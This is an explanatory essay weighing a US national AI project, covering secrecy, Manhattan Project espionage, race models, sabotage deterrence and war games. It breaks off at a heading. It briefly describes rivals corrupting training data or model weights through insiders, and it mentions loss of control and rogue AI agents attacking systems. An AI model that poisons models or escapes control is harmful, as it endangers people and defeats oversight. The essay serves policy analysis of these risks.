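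The most important secrecy measure is to let each person know only part of the work, but this also makes it harder for researchers to help one another. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted scientists to know only what their own jobs required. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, held regular talks for its scientists anyway, because he thought open discussion would solve problems faster.

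Secrecy cannot protect methods that researchers around the world already know. In CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, Major General Jake Kwon and Benjamin Jensen argue that today's race relies on known mathematics and model designs, so it needs a large network of companies more than secluded groups of scientists. Chessen and Martell think that trying to keep knowledge of AGI secret would probably fail and would slow American progress.

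A secret project could still delay the spread of new discoveries, perhaps for months. It might become better at this if AI did most of the research, because the newest methods would then be in files on guarded computers and few people would understand them. But fewer people would also be able to notice a dangerous mistake.

### Hiding the system's abilities, or the project itself

Military planners might want to hide what a system can do so they can surprise an enemy. A lab can keep a model's abilities secret for a while by testing it privately and not releasing it, but this becomes much harder once customers use the model or the armed forces attack someone with it. Even American officials may not know what the labs have. Harris and Harris suggested in 2025 that China might know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the US government did. The early-access order of 2026 should help to close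 that gap.

Silence can also reveal a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. If every leading American lab suddenly stopped releasing models, Chinese analysts could draw a similar conclusion, though they would not know exactly what the new systems could do.

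The project's existence would be the hardest thing to hide. A site that used Berg and Ho's 7.4 gigawatts would need slightly more electricity than the world's largest nuclear plant can produce. Satellites could photograph the power lines, substations and construction work. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the site would also need an enormous cooling system to release it outdoors. Burying the computers would not remove the heat or the need for power. Suppliers in several countries would also know about the orders for chips, turbines and transformers.

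A cloud company that already runs large data centres could disguise the work, but the project would then depend on a company whose staff, suppliers and customers are used to ordinary commercial security.

### What Soviet spies took from the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak and kept its work out of the newspapers, but Soviet spies got in despite its security measures. Major John Lansdale ran an extensive army counterintelligence operation with the FBI, using both visible guards and secret surveillance. Censors at Los Alamos read the residents' mail.

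Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and secret communist, came to the United States with the British scientists who joined the Manhattan Project under the Quebec Agreement. American officials relied on Britain's assurance that he was trustworthy. In 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, including how explosives would squeeze its core. The allies Aschenbrenner wants to include in a national project would likewise bring their own security mistakes.

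Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist at Los Alamos, approached the Soviets independently in 1944 and also told them about this method. Neither man knew that the other was a spy. Soviet intelligence could compare their reports to better judge whether the information was genuine.

The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American plutonium design. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. The Soviets still had to find uranium and build reactors and factories, and by 1951 their own scientists had produced a lighter and more powerful design. Without espionage, they would probably still have ended the American monopoly within a few years.

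Stolen model weights could help a rival more than the stolen bomb design helped the Soviet Union. The Soviets still had to make every part of their bomb, whereas a country with enough suitable chips could start running a stolen model almost at once. That country would still need chips to train a better model.

American officials also learned about the main thefts too late. Fuchs confessed only in January 1950, five months after the Soviet test, and the public did not learn about Hall until the 1990s. The leaders of a national AI project might also wrongly believe for years that they had kept its secrets.

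### One target or several?

Hadshar and Davidson compare the security of one project with that of several. A merger could leave fewer networks and models to defend, and the project could spend more on protecting them than any one company. But China would have a much stronger reason to attack the only American project, and might do so before the project's defences were ready. A very large project might be easier to break into than several smaller ones put together, because some weaknesses increase with the number of people and buildings.

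Suppose, for illustration, that three companies each have a 10 per cent chance of having their best model weights stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 27 per cent (1 − 0.9³). A single national project would be more secure if its own chance of theft was below 27 per cent. But if the government helped each company cut its risk to 5 per cent, the combined chance would fall to about 14 per cent, and the project's risk would have to be lower than that. Advocates should therefore compare a national project with companies that have the government's help, as well as with the companies as they are now.

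Washington could provide that help without a merger. It could vet key staff, share intelligence about attacks and guard the most important data centres. It could also require companies to meet a high security standard at their own expense. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the company neglected security because it expected little punishment for a breach and feared falling behind if it slowed down to improve. He stressed that this was a guess. If he is right, a rule that applied equally to every lab would address both problems.

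Forethought's researchers are unsure whether a single project would be safer overall. They think it might do more to keep superintelligence from weaker states and criminals than from China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have more reason to try.

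## Would a secret project slow the race or speed it up?

Some people who worry about the dangers of superintelligence think the United States should move faster now so that it can move slowly later. As Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought describe the reasoning, only a country with a long lead can stop for some months to test its systems and still finish first. If merging the American labs and pooling their chips lengthened the lead, the United States could go more slowly through the last and most dangerous stage of the work.

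By the earlier estimates, China is six to eight months behind, and pooling would add about seven months to the US lead. Suppose the national project needed six months of extra safety work before training a superintelligence. It would finish that work only one month ahead of China if it started with a seven-month lead, but eight months ahead if it started with a fourteen-month lead. Better security would also help, because China could reduce the lead by stealing the project's work.

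Hadshar and Davidson don't think this settles the matter. Their tentative best guess is that a single Western project would intensify the race with China.

### How China might respond

China could merge its own labs. Suppose its largest AI company has a fifth of the country's AI compute, the share assumed earlier for the largest American lab. A project with all of China's chips would have five times as much, which is worth seven or eight months of progress (ln 5 ÷ ln 13 ≈ 0.63 years). That would cancel the American gain and leave the lead about where it is today, but each country would now have a state project meant to beat the other. Hadshar and Davidson add that the lead could even shrink if China centralised more effectively than the US.

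They think China might also try harder to steal the model weights and blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of advanced chips. A blockade would hurt China too, since Chinese labs still depend heavily on American chips made in Taiwan.

The Soviet and Chinese bomb programmes are precedents for a matching effort. Stalin's spies told him about the Manhattan Project years before the bombing of Hiroshima, but he kept the Soviet programme small. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, he put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a crash programme. China decided to build a bomb in January 1955, after American nuclear threats during the Korean War and a crisis over islands near Taiwan. It tested one in 1964, although the Soviet Union had withdrawn its help four years earlier.

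In both cases the government was reacting to a weapon that the United States had used or threatened to use. A research programme might alarm Beijing less. Americans have been publicly calling for a Manhattan Project for two years, and there is no public sign that China has merged its labs in response. An actual, funded project would be a much stronger provocation, but nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how strong. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge that China may lack the chips to keep up, in which case the American lead would grow.

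Even if the project had a lead, it might not use it to slow down. Congress would have spent hundreds of billions of dollars to beat China, and officials would have to tell it that the computers were idle while China caught up.

### A model in which ignorance is safer

Mathematical work on such races usually starts from *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). In their model, each team is randomly assigned a capability between zero and some maximum, then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI.

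The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.75, there is a 25 per cent chance of a disaster, in which case every team gets 0 points. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 point and each other team gets 1 minus its "enmity". Enmity is 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins and 1 for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In one example, two teams are bitter enemies, with an enmity of 1, and the maximum capability is 2. One team has a capability of 1.5 and the other 1.2. If each team knows only its own capability, each does best by choosing a safety level of half that number. The stronger team chooses 0.75 and wins, with a 25 per cent risk of disaster. It can be fairly careful because its capability of 1.5 is probably higher than the other team's.

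If both teams can see both numbers, that information raises the risk when the race is close. Here, the weaker team drops all its precautions, which gives it a score of 1.2. The stronger team has to cut its safety level to 0.3 to stay ahead, and the risk of disaster rises to 70 per cent. But if the weaker team's capability were only 0.4, it could not win even by taking no precautions, and the stronger team, knowing this, could be completely safe.

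The formulas in the paper also give the average risk over all possible pairs of capabilities:

| Two teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0 | 33 per cent | 42 per cent |
| Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 1 | 0 | 56 per cent | 42 per cent |

When teams are bitter enemies, secrecy about capabilities is safer. This is the best theoretical support for a secret project, since Chinese labs that could not tell how close they were would have less reason to rush. Less hostile teams can be safer with open information, as the second row shows. The zeros are less useful because they apply only when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own.

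Armstrong and colleagues also found that, when capabilities are public, more teams mean more danger. With a maximum capability of 2, five teams that were bitter enemies would run a 67 per cent risk, against 42 per cent for two. That is a reason to merge the American labs. But companies competing for customers are probably less hostile to one another than rival states would be. If the five teams had an enmity of 0.5, their risk would be 45 per cent. On these invented numbers, a merger would barely reduce the risk if it turned a commercial contest among five companies into a bitter one between two states.

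### How much does luck matter?

In that model the team with the highest score always wins, which is rarely true of research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) include luck in their model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Its "decisiveness" parameter sets how reliably better performance leads to victory. A state whose performance is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 1, 77 per cent if it is 6 and 98 per cent if it is 20.

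In the model's main example, with enmity at 0.9, secrecy is safer only if decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, both sides are safer knowing each other's capabilities. When luck matters a good deal, cutting corners does little to improve a state's chances, even in a close race. Openness then mainly lets some states see that they are too far apart for a sprint to be worthwhile.

Whether this helps the case for the national project depends on what kind of problem superintelligence is. On Levin and Maas's "runway", decisiveness is high because everyone knows which problems to fund and extra effort reliably produces progress. Advocates of the project think AI is on the runway. If they are right, hiding capabilities may well be the safer policy. But Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that races generally become more dangerous as they become more decisive, so the race itself would be a worse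 idea.

Their historical examples also support both answers. In the missile-gap episode, Soviet secrecy and boasting helped provoke an American build-up. When the Soviet Union did show what it could do, by launching Sputnik in October 1957, the Americans hurried and put their own satellite in orbit four months later. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had made five more by 1990 without setting off a race.

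South Africa is a poor model for the national project, though. Its secrecy was incomplete, because a Soviet satellite photographed its test site in the Kalahari Desert in 1977 and foreign pressure stopped the planned test. Six bombs are also much easier to hide than a computing site that uses more electricity than New York City. The missile gap is a closer comparison, since China would know that the project existed but would have to guess how well it was going. If Chinese analysts overestimated its progress, they might recommend the risky sprint that secrecy was supposed to prevent.

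### What does the losing side do?

The argument for a larger lead is mostly about how the leading country would behave. But the trailing country also chooses how to behave, and a disaster in a Chinese lab could be as bad for Americans as one in an American lab.

According to Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader, but this does not hold for highly hostile rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise related work by Stafford and others as showing that a larger gap between rivals lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who fell behind developed AI less safely, though a simplified game is only weak evidence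 about governments.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows how a long lead can make things worse. In its model, each of two states either races or "pauses", which means taking full precautions. A state that pauses can still win, but more slowly. If a state that races wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of its system, which harms both countries.

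Suppose a safe win is worth 1, losing to the other side 0 and losing control −2. At the paper's lower setting for technological uncertainty, two evenly matched states would each rather pause if the other does too. But if one has a lead large enough to win 88 per cent of the time when both pause, the laggard would rather race. Its chance of winning is 12 per cent if it pauses too and 38 per cent if it races while the leader pauses. Even with a 15 per cent chance of losing control if it wins, racing raises its expected payoff from 0.12 to about 0.21 (0.38 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 2)). The leader still does better by pausing.

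Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion". On these numbers, extending the lead never makes the laggard stop. It stops only if it thinks losing control would be about four times as bad as winning would be good. A Chinese government that feared superintelligence that much would hold back if the United States did, but not because of the size of the American lead.

The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. Its calculation takes the 15 per cent from a rough reading of expert surveys and assumes that each side decides only once. It shows that a careful American project could still make the world more dangerous by leaving China with nothing to lose by gambling, though it doesn't show that China would behave this way.

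### The trust dilemma

Armstrong and his co-authors assume that somebody will build the AI. Katzke and Futerman ask what happens if both countries can choose not to. They call this a trust dilemma, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint but each races if it expects the other to. The payoffs below are from their example, and higher numbers are better. The paper's printed table swaps the 0 and the 2, but its text makes sense only with the order shown here.

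| One country's payoff | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 2 | 1 |

Holding back is better if the other country is certain to hold back (10 against 2), and racing is better if the other is certain to race (1 against 0). If the chance that the other holds back is *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* on average, and racing is worth 2*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*), which is 1 + *q*. Holding back is better if 10*q* is more than 1 + *q*, so *q* has to be more than 1/9, or about 11 per cent. On these payoffs, a government should hold back even if it is fairly sure that its rival is racing.

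That conclusion depends heavily on the value of 2 for racing alone. Katzke and Futerman set it that low because they expect the winner to risk a war, lose control of its system or lose its democracy. If the value is *T* instead, holding back is the better choice only if *q*, the chance that the other side holds back, is more than 1 ÷ (11 − *T*). That threshold is 20 per cent if *T* is 6 and 50 per cent if *T* is 9.

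If winning alone is worth more than 10, no amount of trust can prevent a race. Suppose it is worth 12. A country then does better by racing whether its rival holds back (12 against 10) or races (1 against 0). Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 10 from mutual restraint. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the game people have in mind when they say a race is inevitable. A race follows even if only one government values its own victory this highly, because the other then has no reason to expect restraint.

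So the dispute depends on how good it would be to win alone. Aschenbrenner imagines a victorious America that has time to make its system safe and shares the benefits with countries that give up their own projects. That outcome could well be worth more than 10. A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, offers a way to compare building alone with mutual restraint. If a safe win is worth *W*, a disaster is worth −*D*, and nothing changes if nobody builds, then building alone is worse when the chance of disaster is more than *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*). That threshold is 50 per cent for someone who thinks a disaster would be as bad as a safe win would be good, and 10 per cent for someone who thinks it would be nine times as bad.

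Another example in Katzke and Futerman's paper shows how much the 1/9 depends on its assumptions. They imagine an America on the point of building superintelligence that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, and would hold back only if it put the chance of Chinese restraint above 90 per cent. The result differs because in this example a successful American project is as good as mutual restraint, and the war and the threat to democracy are left out.

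The threshold also depends on the right-hand column of the table, where Katzke and Futerman rate being left behind at 0 and racing each other at 1. With those ratings, a country that holds back while its rival races gives up very little. Advocates of the project would say that a race America might win is far better than Chinese domination. If mutual racing is worth 5 and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold rises from 11 to 38 per cent.

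In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find a similar dividing line. Countries tend to speed up when the benefits of being first exceed the dangers they see in haste. When the dangers are greater, countries may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. The researchers assume that one of the two countries will certainly build AGI, so cooperation in their model means going carefully. Root (2026), also at RAND, likewise finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding the accumulated risks of misuse and misalignment could make cooperation possible.

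The heads of two leading labs have described preferences like those in a trust dilemma. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Neither man speaks for a government, and it is easy to say one favours a pause when one does not expect it to happen.

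### What a rival cannot see

Secrecy does harm because a state cannot count on a rival's restraint if it cannot see it, but this matters mainly when winning alone is worth between 2 and 10. If winning alone is worth only 2, even a very suspicious government should hold back, so secrecy does little harm. If it is worth more than 10, even complete openness would not help.

Suppose winning alone is worth 9.5, so that China holds back only if it thinks the chance of American restraint is above two-thirds. It initially puts that chance at 50 per cent, then looks for evidence of an American project. If its intelligence agencies would detect 90 per cent of such projects, finding nothing raises its estimate to 91 per cent (0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1)), and it holds back. If American secrecy cut the detection rate to 20 per cent, finding nothing would raise the estimate to only 56 per cent, and China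 would race even if the United States was holding back.

Fudenberg and Koh study what happens when restraint becomes visible only after a delay. Their model has two firms, though they note it may also apply to countries such as the United States and China. Each firm earns more by advancing its technology, but every advance by the leader adds to the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Once the risk is high enough, each would rather stop if the other stops too. If they can see each other perfectly, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops at that point knows its rival will notice at once and, no longer under pressure, will also prefer to stop.

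If the news takes too long to arrive, a firm that stops falls behind while its rival keeps advancing and the danger keeps growing, so neither has a good reason to stop first. Each firm's best response to the other can then be to race forever, which is certain to end in disaster.

The outcome is worse if each firm suspects that its rival might never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium of the model ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, the firms may either stop immediately or race to the end. In that middle range, speeding up detection can at first make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop, but it helps again once detection is fast enough. Making the national project slightly more open would therefore not necessarily calm the race.

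For the national project, this delay matters more than keeping its existence secret. The project would be hard to hide anyway, and *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) adds that the movements of well-known researchers would be a further clue. China would then know that the United States was racing, but a sealed site could be very effective at hiding a decision to slow down.

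Aschenbrenner's three-month delay for safety would look to outsiders like three more months of development. The site might use as much electricity as before, because safety research also needs computers. The United States would use up three months of its lead, and China would have no reason to slow down in return. The delay might still be worthwhile if the lead was long enough, but it would protect people only from the American system.

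Armstrong and colleagues found in 2013 that secrecy can reduce the danger, but they warned in a footnote that it can also interfere with building trust and make agreements harder to reach. Secrecy about a project's capabilities is partly separable from secrecy about whether the project is still running. In their model, a close race is dangerous because each side knows how capable the other is, whereas in a trust dilemma each side needs to know whether the other is still building. A government could in principle let outsiders confirm that it had stopped a large training run without showing them its weights or methods.

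Checks of this kind tend to reveal more than intended. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think this is the main reason arms control is so rare. A state has to show enough to reassure its rival but not so much that it endangers itself. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about checks on superintelligence projects, because a project on that scale would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and could be kept apart from the computers that run military systems. The national project would be harder to check, because its designers would have built the site to keep Chinese observers out.

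## Would China let the project finish?

In the previous section's games, each country could either race or hold back. A country that is losing can also try to stop its rival. If China believed an American project was about to make the United States unbeatable, it might damage the project's computers, so the project would have to withstand an attack as well as finish first.

### The threat of sabotage

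*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is built around this possibility. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang, now Meta's AI chief, ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper argues that states will sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence, and that the threat of sabotage restrains them all. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD).

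China would have a reason to stop the project because the United States could use superintelligence to dominate it, or could lose control of the system and endanger everyone, including China. American promises of good behaviour would do little to reassure Beijing. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia would take no comfort from an assurance that the United States would use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

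Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a series of increasingly aggressive responses. A rival starts with espionage, to learn what to attack. Its hackers or recruited insiders can then secretly corrupt the training data or the model weights, so that the finished model performs poorly. The precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges while showing operators normal readings. If this fails, the rival can openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant. The next step is missile strikes on the data centre, which Hendrycks and his co-authors think are probably unnecessary. The most aggressive response is to threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

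They say this is already the situation, whether or not governments have announced it, because attacking an AI project is much easier than defending one. The largest data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, security at most labs is poor, and a determined state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise suggests that mutual sabotage may be the default if sabotage is easy enough.

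There is little public sign of such restraint so far. American labs have handed more and more of their research over to AI since 2025, and no foreign state is publicly known to have wrecked the training of a leading model. A possible reply is that no lab has yet handed AI research over to AI completely, which is the paper's main concern.

To keep the situation stable, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments explain the escalation ladder to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a small cyberattack for the start of a war. It also proposes building large data centres far from cities and letting rivals check what the chips are doing, perhaps with AI inspectors that do not reveal commercial secrets. Finally, it would discourage states from hardening their AI projects against attack. This idea has a Cold War precedent. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed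 to limit missile defences, because a country that could block its enemy's missiles might be tempted to strike first.

The designers of the national project want it to be tightly secured. Hendrycks and his co-authors object that a Manhattan Project for AGI assumes "rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide" (the death of everyone).

### If spying works, and if it fails

Katzke and Futerman argue that this creates a dilemma for the advocates. If Chinese spies can get into the project, China can copy the work and keep pace. If secrecy keeps them out, China has more reason to use force and may attack before the project finishes.

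They don't expect China to start a full nuclear war. It might hope that a limited attack, with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, would lead to only a limited war. They think having non-nuclear options could make China more likely to attack, because a non-nuclear attack would seem less likely to bring massive retaliation. A project that put its best people and computers in one guarded place would also give the attacker a single target.

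Successful spying could also lead China to attack. By the earlier estimate, the United States has about 16 times China's AI compute, so if China stole a model that could do AI research, it could run far fewer copies. It might still fall behind, and it would know precisely how fast. But theft might instead make an attack less likely. One reply beneath Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* argues that stealing a rival's weights is itself a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap. China might feel safer three months behind with stolen models than fourteen months behind with no view of US progress.

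Katzke and Futerman consider three conditions under which the United States could build superintelligence without a serious risk of war.

China might let the project finish because it had not yet recognized what superintelligence could do. Katzke and Futerman reply that the United States would then have no reason to race, though an American planner might still want to finish before China became interested. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have evidence of it. But it would be strange to count on this while Congress was openly funding a huge project to build it, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect Chinese analysts to be as alert to the stakes as American ones.

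The United States might mislead China about how close it was to success. Katzke and Futerman doubt this, because the project would be hard to hide. A sealed site could still hide the project's progress, but if Chinese analysts could not tell whether it was two months or two years from finishing, they might advise their leaders to act as if it were two months.

China might also hold off because it expected to win, but only if the race were so close that neither side had anything to spare for safety. That condition conflicts with the aim of pooling the country's chips, which is to give the United States room to be careful. By the earlier arithmetic, pooling could extend the US lead to about fourteen months, which would help convince China that it could not catch up.

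### Would the threat restrain anyone?

Katzke and Futerman treat the danger of attack as a reason not to race. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope the same danger can keep the peace, but many of their critics doubt that it can.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, researchers on AI policy, argue that nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. AI improves in small steps, so a state could move towards superintelligence without ever doing anything that obviously justified an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state crosses a clear enough line when a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AI without human help. They add that deterrence can work even when the line is vague. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has shut down the American power grid.

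In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis worries that a state that crossed this line might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time at months to years, and the evidence on how long experiments take supports this longer estimate. That evidence is less useful for telling when a state has crossed the line. Labs whose AI already writes most of their code will probably reach full automation gradually, and even their own managers may disagree about when it happened.

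A foreign government would find it harder still. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold treats this as the main problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* and warns that a sudden advance could catch other states off guard. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), fear instead that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that both dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposals, which include inspections to reduce them. Their reply is fair but incomplete, because a government that has promised to attack at a certain point has to trust its spies about when that point arrives. Intelligence can be wrong, as it was when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

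Developers could also make their projects harder to hit. Wildeford and Delaney suggest they might train models across many sites or move into bunkers. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that such defences would take considerable time and effort and make a developer much less competitive. Building them would also confirm to everyone else what the state was trying to do. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect better chips and methods to make any such deterrence temporary. If builders eventually need fewer chips, they can hide them more easily. Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept this and hope only for some years of restraint, during which states could set up proper inspections.

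A project might recover from an attack. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos blew up the plant at Vemork that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research. The plant was working again within months. American bombers attacked it in November, and in February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying the remaining heavy water to Germany. An American AI project would have far more money and spare equipment than Vemork. If each successful attack delayed it by two months, China would need seven to erase a fourteen-month lead, and the defenders would learn something from each. China could do more lasting damage by destroying the factories that make the chips, but most of those are in Taiwan, and attacking them would be a much bigger step towards war.

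Rehman and colleagues make a more basic objection. A state loses its project whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked, so it has no reason to give in. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less alarming methods of research. If it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would at least know its intentions. Ignoring the threat also risks a greater loss than giving in, since the state may lose billions of dollars of equipment and end up at war.

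Sabotage deterrence requires leaders to understand the threat in roughly the same way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it would work only if important people already believed in it, and they recall the old worry from nuclear planning that somebody always fails to get the message. In a game-theory study for RAND, Root finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome but that the option of pre-emptive strikes makes the situation less stable. His result supports the view of Hendrycks and his co-authors that states may sabotage each other's projects, but it also supports their critics' doubts about how safe that would be.

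### Could the United States deter an attack?

Advocates of the national project reply that the United States could defend the site and threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney describe, without endorsing, a strategy in which Washington would commit in advance to massive retaliation, harden the data centres and make it hard for China to tell how far the work had got. They call this risky but note that it keeps a decisive American victory possible, and they aren't convinced that it is riskier than sabotage deterrence without agreed rules.

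They also point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same threat to show that vague red lines work. If that threat has protected the power grid, it might also protect a superintelligence project.

Past attacks on nuclear programmes give the advocates some support. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. None of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials raised the idea in 1969, when China had a few bombs, but neither country attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja compare sabotage deterrence to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but that comparison is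 a poor guide to what China would dare to do to the United States, which, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how defence and retaliation might affect China's choice. Suppose Chinese leaders rate American domination as a loss of 100 points and nuclear war as a loss of 200. The expected benefit of an attack is 100 multiplied by how likely they think the project is to lead to domination and by the chance that the attack prevents it. The expected loss is 200 multiplied by the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war.

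| Attack | Chance it stops the project | Chance of nuclear war | Benefit if China is 50 per cent sure | Benefit if China is 90 per cent sure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret cyberattack | 10 per cent | 1 per cent | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| Missile strike | 60 per cent | 25 per cent | 30 | 54 | 50 |
| Missile strike on a hardened site | 30 per cent | 25 per cent | 15 | 27 | 50 |

On these numbers, China would try a cyberattack even if it were only half sure of the danger. It would use missiles only if it were nearly certain and the site was not yet hardened. Hardening would therefore prevent a missile strike if the builders finished it before China became nearly certain. But that gives China a reason to attack before the work is finished.

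Threatening to retaliate would also deter China, but it would increase the risk of nuclear war. If American threats raised the chance that a cyberattack led to nuclear war from 1 to 5 per cent, China's expected loss would rise from 2 to 10, and it would do better to leave the project alone. The United States would then run a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war whenever it blamed China for a cyberattack, rightly or wrongly.

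Defence could also take a less provocative form. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare for enemies with AI-enabled weapons, whoever leads the race. It doesn't present this as a way to win. If either the United States or China could withstand the other's new weapons, it would have less reason to attack the laboratory developing them.

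### What players did in the war games

Nobody can test these arguments on real governments, so researchers have tried games. The best-documented is Intelligence Rising, which dates from 2018. Two teams play governments, usually those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. On each turn, the teams choose up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decide which AI technologies to research, without knowing what the others will do. They can keep their choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, taking account of each team's budget and its diplomatic, military and cyber power. A team that reaches the most advanced AI, roughly AGI, usually has to roll dice to find out whether its system is safe.

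*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Players tended to form an American bloc and a Chinese one, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. When both governments mostly left the companies alone, the American companies tended to pull ahead, which sometimes provoked a violent response from China. Governments feared an AI that their rival controlled, but some also attacked because they thought the rival's companies were neglecting safety and might lose control of their AI.

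The theft of model weights or methods was among the most common events in the games, which suggests that spying did not reliably prevent fighting. Teams also often lied. For example, a company would sign a treaty to stop advancing AI until the safety work was done, then continue in secret. Last-minute negotiations usually failed, and some of the agreements players reached collapsed into cyber or military conflict. As the facilitators ran more games, they became more worried about war and came to think that a good outcome often depended on an earlier agreement to respect the independence of other states, democratic or not. Without such an agreement, a country that was behind could see the leader's new AI as a threat to its existence.

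These findings are only suggestive. The three facilitators designed the game, judged the players' moves and helped write the paper. They filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games, and they don't report how often the losing side attacked. In at least 25 games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to, so they already knew the arguments. Many of the games also took place before ChatGPT made advanced AI a public issue.

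Games have other limits that better record-keeping would not remove. Two or three people playing for an afternoon are poor stand-ins for the Chinese leadership, and their decisions don't put their own families in danger. Players who know that the game is about to end have little reason for restraint. The rules also made the most advanced AI overwhelmingly important, so no game could show whether real superintelligence would be. Games can still show planners how a sensible-looking strategy might go wrong, and in these games a large lead often did not settle the outcome.

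In a later exercise, part of RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants played the president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found that they needed to establish who or what was responsible before they could shape an international response. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage deters whether or not the victim can identify the saboteur, since a project that fears sabotage has reason to be careful either way. But the US would need to know who was responsible before it retaliated. If a training run at the national project failed for no clear reason, officials might have to decide within hours whether the cause was China, a fault or the AI itself.

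### How a race could turn nuclear

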